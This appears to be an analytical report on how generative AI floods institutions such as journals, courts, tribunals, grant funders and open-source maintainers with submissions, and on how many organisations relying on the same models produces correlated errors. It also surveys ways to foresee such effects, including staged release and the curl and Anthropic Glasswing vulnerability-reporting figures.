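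When the editors compared papers by the same author, the AI score no longer predicted rejection, so these figures don't show that AI makes a paper worse. People who write weaker papers may use AI more. The journal's workload is the same either way. It has increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60, all volunteers, and some deputy editors now handle more than 250 papers a year.

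Reviewers also use AI, and more than 30% of recent reviews show some AI writing. Heavily AI-written reviews focus more on a paper's theory and less on its data, even after allowing for differences between papers and between reviewers. They had no measurable effect on decisions, probably because editors give them less weight and rely more on their own judgment.

The study covers one journal in one field, and the detector can't identify AI use in analysis. The editors also report a sharp fall in writing quality, but their main measure is a readability formula that penalises long words and sentences. The problem probably extends beyond this journal, though. Naito cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference, were written entirely by AI.

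### Courts and tribunals

Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, leaving out those brought by prisoners. The share brought by people without a lawyer, known as pro se litigants, stayed near 11% from 2005 to 2022, then reached 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year and 16.8% in 2025. The number of pro se cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, and eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 29,323 for 2026 as of May. The number of cases with lawyers did not fall. Pro se cases grew in areas that depend mostly on a clear account of the facts, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and hardly at all in patents or securities fraud.

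By spring 2025, each pro se case also generated 38% more docket entries (filings, orders and hearings) in its first 180 days than before AI. Because there were more of these cases, the total number of entries per court for pro se cases rose 158%. Each case with a lawyer generated 23% more entries. Under the queue model, cases in an overloaded court should take longer to finish, but pro se cases did not. The courts may have had time to spare, or judges may be giving each filing less attention, and the data don't show which.

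Shah and Levy don't claim to have shown that AI caused the rise, because everyone got access to it at once, which left no comparison group. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* proposes other causes. One is hardship, since people who fall behind on debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer. This fits poorly because almost all the growth came from people bringing cases, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly. Another is that federal agencies cut back enforcement in 2025, leaving people to sue for themselves. This may explain part of the 2025 jump, but the share had already risen well before then.

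The response also raises doubts about AI detectors. Shah and Levy's detector flagged one of 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. It flagged 1% of complaints from 2023 and 18% from early 2026, in a sample that included lawyers' work. False alarms can't explain that rise, and any AI text the detector missed would make the true share higher. AI very probably caused a good part of the growth in pro se cases.

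More people reach court, but they rarely win. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared complaints with strong signs of AI drafting to other pro se complaints from the same period. The AI-drafted complaints cited about 37% more law per thousand words, yet courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. People with weaker cases may be more likely to use AI, so this doesn't show that AI drafting caused the higher dismissal rate. Shah and Levy found little change in the overall mix of outcomes.

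Overload at one institution can also spread to another. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* describes the federal court in Vermont, where cases filed by people representing themselves rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the growth came from immigrants asking the court to make a federal agency decide their long-delayed applications for green cards or citizenship. Guides on Reddit advised them to draft the complaint with Microsoft Copilot and pay a lawyer $150 to check it.

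Australia's Fair Work Commission, a tribunal for workplace disputes, shows what happens when reviewers have less time for each case. It used to receive just over 30,000 cases and applications a year, but received 44,075 in 2024/25, according to Gadens' *The impact of generative AI on the Fair Work Commission*. By August 2026 its workload had risen more than 70% in three years. *FWC issues guidance note on AI use* (QLS Proctor, 2026) reports that the Commission's president, Justice Adam Hatcher, said the labour market did not explain this. The Commission has since shortened its settlement conferences, and *Shortened settlement conferences at Fair Work Commission driven by heavy caseloads* (So, 2026) attributes the change to limited funding as well as caseload. Workers and employers, including those who never used AI, therefore get less help in reaching agreement.

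### Grants and public consultations

Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026) reports a warning from Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon of University College London, who found that applications to 12 funders in seven national or regional research systems rose 57% between ChatGPT's launch and the end of 2025. The analysis had no comparison group, so tighter university budgets may explain some of the increase. A funder that could fund 20% of applications before such a rise could fund fewer than 13% afterwards on the same budget.

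Rees and Wilsdon also expect proposals to become harder to tell apart, because AI improves the writing of ordinary ideas more than that of excellent ones. Employers have a similar difficulty telling applicants apart when every cover letter is well tailored. In the longer term, Rees and Wilsdon worry that AI agents will both write proposals and help review them, so that funders end up rewarding whatever most resembles past winners.

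Evidence on public consultations is thinner. Apart from examples such as the comments on Southern California's clean-air proposal, most of the case for wider harm is argument. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues make it most fully, and overload is one of seven failure modes on their list:

1. *Belief homogenisation.* Many people draft and think with a few similar models, so public debate contains a narrower range of arguments.
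2. *Belief reinforcement.* Assistants that remember their users and aim to please them make existing beliefs harder to revise.
3. *Congested bureaucracy.* Officials receive more submissions than they can read.
4. *Epistemic flood.* A plausible fake is cheaper to make than to check. In March 2022 a crude fake video of Ukraine's president calling for surrender still forced his government to spend time refuting it.
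5. *Unauditable authority.* Officials make so many decisions with opaque AI systems that nobody can properly check them.
6. *Normative centralisation.* Governments buy models whose built-in rules come from the developer, which gives the developer a say in questions that elected officials should settle.
7. *Power concentration.* As AI replaces people's work, citizens lose some of the leverage that made governments answer to them.

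The group thinks all seven problems are already visible to some degree, but the strength of the evidence varies widely. Figures from courts and journals support the claim about congestion fairly well. For belief reinforcement, the group cites an experiment with 900 people in which GPT-4 was more persuasive when it had personal data about them, but that doesn't show that beliefs harden over months of use. One problem can also lead to another. For instance, an agency that uses AI to sort a flood of comments may clear its backlog but end up with decisions nobody can audit.

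### Who gains access?

Some of the new submissions come from people who had a good reason to write but couldn't do it before. According to Wolters Kluwer's (2026) summary, the Fair Work Commission's guidance lists administrative, cognitive and emotional barriers that once made some applicants give up before lodging a claim. AI lowers those barriers, which helps applicants but adds to the tribunal's load. *What does the FWC's new AI guidance mean?* (McNamara, 2026) mentions a worker without a lawyer who used AI to build his case and won a landmark decision at the Commission.

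Shah and Levy's counts are the best evidence of a wider benefit. Pro se cases that settled within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some of those people might have settled without suing, or found a lawyer, but many probably received something they would not otherwise have had. Outright wins still make up less than 1% of the pro se cases that end that early. Levy told MLex, for *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that it was unclear whether people were getting more justice in substance.

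The new litigants may also not be the poorest. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of pro se plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford to file, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

AI gives people who write in a second language help that used to cost money, but it hasn't yet brought them much success at the journal Organization Science. Papers whose authors all worked in countries where English is not the main language were about 32 percentage points more likely to fail the first screening, and using AI did not narrow that gap.

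### Fees, caps, waits and screens

Any barrier that limits a surge in submissions can also shut out people with good claims. How many it shuts out depends on who is sending the extra submissions.

A flat fee mostly deters people short of money. Filing a federal case already costs $405, and by Cohen-Sasson's figures about three quarters of the additional cases filed without a lawyer came from people who had no fee waiver. A small increase would probably not stop them, while a large one would shut out poorer people with good claims. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest that journals consider a fee that rises with each paper an author has under review. That would target volume more precisely, but it would also charge more to researchers who produce a lot of good work.

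*Caps* limit how much each person can submit. According to Naito, the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two a month in 2026. Caps work against a few people who each submit a great deal, but they would do little in federal courts. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79.4% of the complaints with signs of AI drafting came from people appearing in court for the first time. Rees says that funders' short-term fixes often pass work to universities. For example, if a funder capped applications per university, each university would have to hold its own competition first, and junior researchers with few allies might be eliminated before the funder saw their ideas.

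*Waiting periods* ration review by delaying some submissions. Naito proposes scoring each submission on features that a clerk can count, such as pages and references, and admitting only as much as reviewers can handle. People who exceed the limit could face a longer wait, tied to their identity. In simulations with assumed growth rates, this delayed overload by a median of three years more than hiring and training alone. Naito acknowledges that a dismissed worker with rent to pay often can't wait a year for a ruling, while a large company can.

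*Identity checks* stop one person from posing as thousands, which should help with fake public comments. They don't reduce the volume when a million real people each send a comment, and they may keep out people who lack documents or are afraid to give their name to the state.

*AI screening* would reject some papers that editors want, though it is the most tempting response because it seems to burden nobody. If Organization Science had automatically rejected every paper whose abstract scored over 30% on an AI detector, it would have turned away a quarter of its submissions since ChatGPT's release, including 55 of the 485 papers that its editors invited authors to revise. A threshold of 70% would have rejected only 15 of those papers, but only a tenth of all submissions. Authors would also learn to rewrite their text until it passed. Gartenberg and colleagues oppose automatic rejection for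 this reason and would use scores only to help editors decide which papers need a closer look.

In *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe an arms race in which employers use AI to screen AI-written applications and reviewers use it to assess papers that AI may have written. They don't expect institutions to win for good, since capable models now run on a laptop, but they still want them to use AI defensively. They would judge senders' use of AI by how it affects the balance of power. Rich people could always hire writers, so a chatbot that helps a resident write to a legislator makes access more equal, while a lobbyist who uses one to invent a thousand residents misrepresents the public. This is a good test of which uses to punish, but it doesn't reduce the number of submissions.

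Disclosure has the same weakness. Since 20 October 2026, the Fair Work Commission has required people to state when and how they used generative AI and to check that their documents are correct and relevant (*Use of AI in Commission cases*, 2026). The checking should remove some invented case law, but staff still have to read every claim.

Agencies could base consultations on something other than letters. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe online platforms where people vote on short statements and software looks for points that opposing groups share, so sending more text gives no advantage. Agencies can also choose a panel of citizens by lot, which makes it hard for a campaign to fill the panel with its supporters. Both methods still need a way to confirm that participants are real people. Neither would suit a court, where each person has a right to a decision on their own case.

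## What happens when many organisations rely on the same models?

Institutions that receive more applications than they can read often buy software to sort them, and many buy it from the same few suppliers. Suppose the same people apply to three employers, and each employer rejects 20% of them. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all three reject a given person is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If they all use the same model with the same settings, they reject the same 20%. Each employer rejects 20% in both cases, so none would notice the change in its own records.

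### The same people turned away

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed a measure of this effect:

homogenisation = share of people who fail everywhere ÷ (failure rate 1 × failure rate 2 × …)

The denominator is the share that would fail everywhere if the decisions were independent. A result of 1 means failures overlap no more than they would by chance. In the example, the result is 0.20 ÷ 0.008, or 25. "Failure" can mean a model's mistake or a rejection. If it means a rejection, a high result isn't always unfair, since every law firm should reject an applicant for a lawyer's job who hasn't passed the bar exam.

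*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani et al., 2023) examines commercial AI systems from 2020 to 2022. It records outcomes in a table with a row for each person or case and a column for each system. A row containing only failures is a "systemic failure". On a set of spoken digits, three companies' systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. Systemic failures were more common than independent errors would produce in all eleven datasets, even though rival companies had built the systems. Improvements also tended to miss the cases that every system got wrong. When one system improved, only 10% of the errors it fixed were ones that both of its rivals also made, though such errors were 27% of those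 it could have fixed.

The best evidence from real decisions concerns pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants using online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics used 555 models across 1,746 positions, but it stored each applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days. Among people who applied to four positions, the software recommended rejecting 10% from all four. It recommended rejecting 42% of applications overall, so the figure would have been about 3% if the recommendations had been independent. Among people who applied to ten positions, it recommended rejecting 4% from all ten.

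The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment involving 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants whom every company ignored was about what independent decisions would produce. The two datasets differ in many ways, including the kinds of job, so the comparison doesn't prove that the shared supplier caused the whole difference. Applicants could also have avoided some of the rejections by applying elsewhere. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, every applicant passed at least 52 of them. In a simulation where people applied more widely to similar jobs, they needed 25 applications to cut the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

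*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that when employers share a hiring algorithm, it changes who is left without work but not how many people are. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten end up jobless whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. An employer that loses its first choice to a rival moves on to the next candidate, so someone passed over by one firm may still be hired by another.

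This is a good objection to counting screening rejections as lost jobs. It applies less well where the number of places isn't fixed, for example if lenders approve everyone whose score passes a threshold. Who is left out also matters, since one algorithm's mistakes could keep the same person out of work for years. The pymetrics data cover recommendations, not hires, so they can't show how often that happens.

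Some applicants may even gain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated a job market using real CVs and found that successful applicants got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model, because the same people received several offers and could choose among them. Applying to more firms also helped less. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with about seven times when firms ranked people at random.

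### A better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Shared algorithms can also hurt the employers that use them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) considers two firms that each hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or a shared algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

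Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own evaluator puts the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Using a standard model of ranking errors, the average value of each firm's hire works out as follows:

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
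| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, each gets 6.18, less than the 6.21 each would get if neither did. If the algorithm wrongly ranks the best candidate last, neither firm hires that person, whereas a second, independent evaluator might have spotted the mistake.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen whenever two conditions hold:

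- *Preference for the first position.* When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either one is still better on average than the second candidate in the same ranking.
- *Preference for weaker competition.* The firm that hires second gets a better candidate on average if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the human evaluators. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would rather use its own evaluator, because an independent opinion is worth more than a copy of its rival's. As the algorithm becomes more accurate, it reaches a point where the firm does equally well with either. By the second condition, the firm is then worse off than if both firms used their own evaluators. If the algorithm improves slightly more, adopting it becomes the best choice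 for both firms, but both are still worse off than if they had used their own evaluators.

Whether the conditions hold depends on how errors arise in the rankings. They always hold in the Mallows model, used for the table above, where each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. The Plackett–Luce model instead fills each place by a separate random draw from the remaining candidates, with better candidates more likely to be drawn. The second name on a shared list is then as good as the first name on a new one, so the conditions never hold and sharing does no harm. Nobody knows which model better describes real hiring software.

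The loss is also often small. It is about 0.5% in the table and about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, and a much more accurate algorithm leaves both firms better off. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that firms choosing selfishly get at least half the total value of the best arrangement, however many firms and algorithms there are. The proof assumes that no candidate has a negative value and that each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. An algorithm biased against a group could break the second assumption. The guarantee then weakens gradually as the bias grows, and the possible loss is unlimited only if the bias is unlimited.

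### Do different models make different mistakes?

Buying a different company's model gives an employer less protection from monoculture than it seems to, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong on one test, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. In a hiring simulation, 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants independently.

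Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions whose answers are now known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For human forecasters the usual figure is 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters have equally accurate forecasts and each pair's errors have correlation r, averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

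n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models, so someone who consults all three gets little more than one opinion.

These models are now old, but a newer study also found overlap. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, including some released in 2026, on ten sets of questions. They estimated how differently two models write by measuring how well a compression program could shrink their answers together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is maximum overlap, the overlap in wrong answers averaged 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for the pairs that wrote most differently. Choosing models that write differently might therefore roughly halve the overlap, but it would not remove it.

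All these figures depend on how much agreement is expected by chance. Even unrelated models will make many of the same mistakes on hard questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the data behind the 60% figure, allowing for differences in question difficulty. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But this correction can also hide real monoculture. If all the models in a study share a blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when analysed alone, and their similarities appeared only when other companies' models were added. On a second dataset with more varied models, some monoculture remained under every reasonable baseline.

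The right baseline for measuring shared errors depends on the question. Someone choosing several models to check each other's work needs to know whether their errors are linked beyond what the difficulty of the cases explains. If every model misjudges a person, that person is shut out whatever the explanation, so Toups and colleagues deliberately left difficulty out of their baseline. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt tested 50 models and found that they were similar, but that changing the prompt produced some variety.

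### Do people's ideas become more alike?

Language models produce a narrow range of answers. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) found in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* that models wrote only positive reviews of books that had divided readers, although their training data contained a wider range of opinions. Narrowing can help, since the models also wrote efficient code more often. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's.

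*Algorithmic Monoculture*, a blog post by elmerdata, describes a controlled experiment by Padmakumar and He (2024) in which people wrote essays with or without AI. Essays written with InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, were more like one another, but those written with the basic GPT-3 model were not. The similarity came from the text the AI contributed, while people's own sentences were as varied as before. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that AI made individuals' work more creative but the collection as a whole less diverse.

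Spiro found no narrowing outside the laboratory. The study followed 179 questions that opened on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, before ChatGPT's release and closed well after it. Forecasts did not become less varied, and they moved towards the models' answers no more than the eventual outcomes could explain. This is weak evidence against narrowing, because the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled and beat all three models, so they had little reason to copy the models. Before ChatGPT, people on the site tended to be wrong about the same topics as the models, which suggests that the models learned some of their biases from people.

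Short experiments show that AI can make people's writing more alike, but there is little evidence on whether it narrows the ideas of a whole profession or country. In one experiment, InstructGPT made people's writing more alike but basic GPT-3 did not. This suggests that the effect comes from the later stages of training, which developers could change.

### Failures between components

Organisations can also share only part of a system. Neumann and Singh use the word "cascade" for a process in which each component's output changes what the next one does. In their example of a workplace chatbot, a passing remark leads to a formal report. The decisive step is an outside classification service's "crisis" label, which sends the case down a different path with its own intervention plan. If hundreds of employers buy that service, the same harmless remark could lead to a report at all of them, even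 if their chatbots use different language models.

Nobody involved sees the whole sequence. The classification company sees the message and perhaps records of late-night work sessions sent with it, but not the report. The organisation that trained the language model may not know that this employer uses it, because anyone can download the model. The employer sees a report but may not know why the service chose that label, and the employee sees only a sympathetic reply. This makes it hard to decide who is responsible. Publishing the model's inner workings wouldn't solve the problem, because the filters, databases and outside services around it can remain private.

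Testing the finished product would show that something is wrong but not which component caused it, so Neumann and Singh want auditors to trace how components affect one another as well. They compare the finished system to a blended soup, from which no one can remove a single ingredient to check whether it spoiled the taste. Some systems now choose their tools as they run, so the same request may use different components each time. Neumann and Singh base their argument on invented cases, and no one yet knows how often errors cascade through real systems and cause harm.

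There is more evidence on groups of AI agents, though it comes mostly from simulations. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten copies of a model trade in a simulated market, where prices should combine the traders' separate opinions into a better forecast. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone. The gap is within the margin of error, so the nine extra agents brought no clear benefit. The errors of agents built on the same model had a correlation of 0.68, so by the formula above the ten were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The paper links this correlation to preference optimisation, which trains models towards answers that people rate highly.

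A group can also do worse than its members in ways that accuracy doesn't measure, as when organisations of agents scored lower on ethics than single agents. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes larger versions of the problem, using scenarios rather than experiments. In one, trading agents in an electricity market all follow one another and make prices swing. The Bank of England raised a similar concern about finance in April 2025, according to elmerdata, warning that traders who rely on a few similar models could take increasingly similar positions.

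### What a test of one model can show

Suppose a model wrongly rejects a good applicant, who applies to five employers. Any employer that doesn't use the model has a 20% chance of rejecting the applicant, independently of the others. If 10% of employers use the model, the chance of five rejections is about 0.2%. If half use it, the chance is 8%, and if 90% use it, 66%. The model makes the same mistake in all three cases, so a test of the model would give the same score.

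An assessor can still work out this curve before release by finding out which people the model misjudges and whether other popular models misjudge the same people. The second check matters because a model with 30% of the market does more damage if its rivals share its errors. Kim and colleagues point out that this check takes little extra work, since public leaderboards already test many models on the same questions. An assessor can also test whether different prompts or settings lead to different decisions, and whether a new version fixes mistakes that its rivals still make.

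Assessors also need to break results down by use. Across all of pymetrics' applications, every racial group's pass rate was at least four fifths of the highest group's, the usual American threshold for investigating discrimination. When Bommasani, Bana and colleagues checked each position separately, the pass rate for Black applicants fell below that threshold in about 11% of the testable positions, by a margin that chance would rarely produce.

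An assessor can't learn a model's market share from the model itself, although EU law already treats a model's reach as one sign of risk. The host's usage records show only part of that share, and an employer that buys screening software may not know which model is inside it. New York City requires yearly bias audits of hiring software, but as elmerdata points out, those audits don't count how many employers use the same tool. Suppliers of screening software could work that out from their customer lists, and a regulator that collected the lists could estimate how many applicants face the same model at every employer they try.

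## Can a developer foresee downstream effects before release?

Before a model's release, nobody knows how many employers will rely on it, and once thousands do, withdrawing it is disruptive. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes this problem for technology in general. A new technology is easy to change, but people don't yet know what needs changing. By the time they know, whole industries depend on it and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gives the example of a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

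Collingridge doubted that better prediction would solve the dilemma and advised choosing options that are easy to reverse. A company can replace a model on its own servers overnight, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded, and a new model won't bring back the members of an abandoned forum. So developers still need some way to learn about effects early.

### Maps of harm and expert forecasts

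The cheapest method is to map the routes by which harm could spread. Assessors ask what the system makes cheaper, who will receive more of it, and how those people will respond. They can check their map against existing lists of risks, such as the one by Slattery and colleagues, which combines 74 earlier frameworks and sorts most of their 1,725 risks into 24 groups. A map gives no probabilities, so it is hard to prove wrong. Researchers could take maps drawn before past releases and count the harms they missed and the predicted harms that never happened, but no one seems to have done this.

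Experts can estimate the probabilities of harms. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to estimate how severe the harm from each of the 24 groups of risk would be in the next five years. They used a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The top level of severity, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

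The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations carry on as they are. They put it at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, which, along with competition between developers, had the highest average severity. With practical precautions, their estimates stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. If the 24 risks were independent, a 5% chance of each would imply a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030, even with precautions. The risks overlap, so the combined chance should be lower, and the figures can't simply be added up. The financial threshold is lower than "catastrophic" suggests, because one bad hurricane can cost $100 billion.

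Nobody can score these forecasts until 2030, and their categories are too broad to guide a particular release. The "weapons and cyberattacks" group, for example, covers people who deliberately use AI to attack, but not a volunteer programmer who receives so many accurate reports of software flaws that no one could read them all. Expert forecasting also has a discouraging record. Philip Tetlock collected political experts' predictions for about two decades and found that, on average, they did no better than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

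### Simulated societies

Developers can also test a product on an artificial society in which language models play the citizens, shoppers or officials. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed about a thousand Americans for two hours each, then had a model answer survey questions in the role of each person. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when they took the survey again two weeks later.

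There is good evidence that a model can imitate individuals in a survey, but downstream effects depend on how people react to one another, which a survey doesn't test. Simulating an event whose outcome researchers already know would be more convincing. They could give simulated job seekers on Freelancer.com an AI writing tool and see whether simulated employers stop trusting tailored letters, as the real ones did. But the real outcome may be in the model's training data, so the event would have to be more recent than that data.

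In simulated markets, language models that set prices raised them much less when the competing agents differed from one another, so the results can depend heavily on the set-up. Assessors can use such simulations to learn which assumptions matter, then check those assumptions in real markets.

### Indicators of how well a society can cope

The same flood of submissions does more damage to a court than to a magazine, which can close its doors for a while. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework (Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the society instead of the AI system. It uses indicators of three things:

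- *Vulnerability* is the set of background conditions that make a society more susceptible to a risk.
- *Coping capacity* is what it has available to absorb a shock and recover from it.
- *Adaptive capacity* is its ability to reduce and prepare for risks over the longer term.

Gandhi and colleagues applied the framework to Australia. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, adapted it to companies that deploy AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. A company increases vulnerability when many organisations come to depend on its product. It increases coping capacity by providing monitoring tools and help after a failure, and adaptive capacity by testing for failures and publishing what it learns. Simons and colleagues applied their version to Microsoft's public documents.

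Neither version has a record of accuracy yet. To build one, researchers would have to score many countries or companies and then see whether the high scorers coped better with later shocks. A company's public documents show what it promises, which may differ from what it does. Simons and colleagues also raise the possible objection that talk of resilience can shift responsibility onto the people who have to adapt.

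Simons and colleagues mention tools that find software weaknesses and help people fix them as a lasting contribution to resilience. That depends on people making the fixes, which has turned out to be harder than finding the weaknesses.

### Staged release

Staged release comes closest to Collingridge's advice. The developer gives the system to a small group first and widens access gradually, so it can measure some effects while the release is still easy to stop. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, releasing larger versions over nine months, and reported no strong evidence of misuse. That release could not show what would happen to courts or forums once millions of people had much better models.

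Releasing a system in small stages works better when the effects quickly reach people the developer can identify. In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, the company knows who receives its reports and publishes running totals.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The company did not release it to the public (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). It gave access to partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation so they could fix their own systems before attackers had similar models.

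Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain many of these projects. When someone reports a flaw, a maintainer has to work out whether it is real and whether it matters, then write a patch to fix it and release a new version.

Early results were very good for organisations that could fix their own code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Businesses using another Anthropic model had patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. People who use Firefox or those businesses' services benefit from these fixes even if they never used either model.

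The open-source projects moved more slowly. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The company was still early in the 90 days it allows before publishing a flaw, and it thought its count missed some patches. It acknowledged that it was adding to the load on an overloaded system and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Staged release had therefore revealed the problem within about six weeks.

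### What the maintainers say

The free data-transfer program curl has billions of installations. The project used to pay people who reported security flaws. AI then made it easy to write convincing reports of flaws that didn't exist, and on 1 February 2026 the project ended the payments, which it has not resumed.

Ending the payments solved the problem only briefly. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides from October, describes the reports returning in large numbers, this time mostly of good quality. Each takes hours or days to assess, and the better ones take longer, but the fix is usually quick once someone has confirmed the flaw. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer of the Linux operating system, said AI reports went from obviously wrong to real about a month before Glasswing began.

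By October curl was receiving about ten new reports a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. If each took only three hours to assess, that would be 30 hours of work a day. Some people advised Stenberg to ignore anything written with AI. He replied in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the reports are typically accurate, so ignoring them would leave curl's users exposed.

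Since 26 October, curl has instead asked people to report minor flaws in public, where more volunteers can help, and has kept only serious ones private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to use the minor flaws, but says he sees no way to avoid it. He writes that all the key maintainers are overloaded and that the project has to act to survive. Most curl users have probably never heard of Glasswing, but they now bear some of the risk created by reports that take little effort to produce.

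In late October, curl joined a new Anthropic service that scans open-source projects at their maintainers' request. On 5 November it received 45 reports of security flaws in one email (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Anthropic's analysis rated 44 as low severity and one as medium. Stenberg writes that other people with AI tools would probably have found the same flaws.

### Counting the fixes

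Anthropic (2026) publishes its totals on a public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the first version in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so readers can compare the totals on the two dates.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to open-source maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

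By November, maintainers had patched 12% of reports, up from 6%, but the number of unpatched reports had tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. The true gap in reporting is a little wider because Anthropic removed duplicates from its November totals, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a much lower figure for fixes. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted the status labels in Anthropic's public ledger of findings and found 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 marked as reported to maintainers. The dashboard's figure of 629 is the better estimate because, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), by the maker of a smaller rival scanner, it includes every reported flaw for which maintainers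 have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. On either count, most reported flaws remain open.

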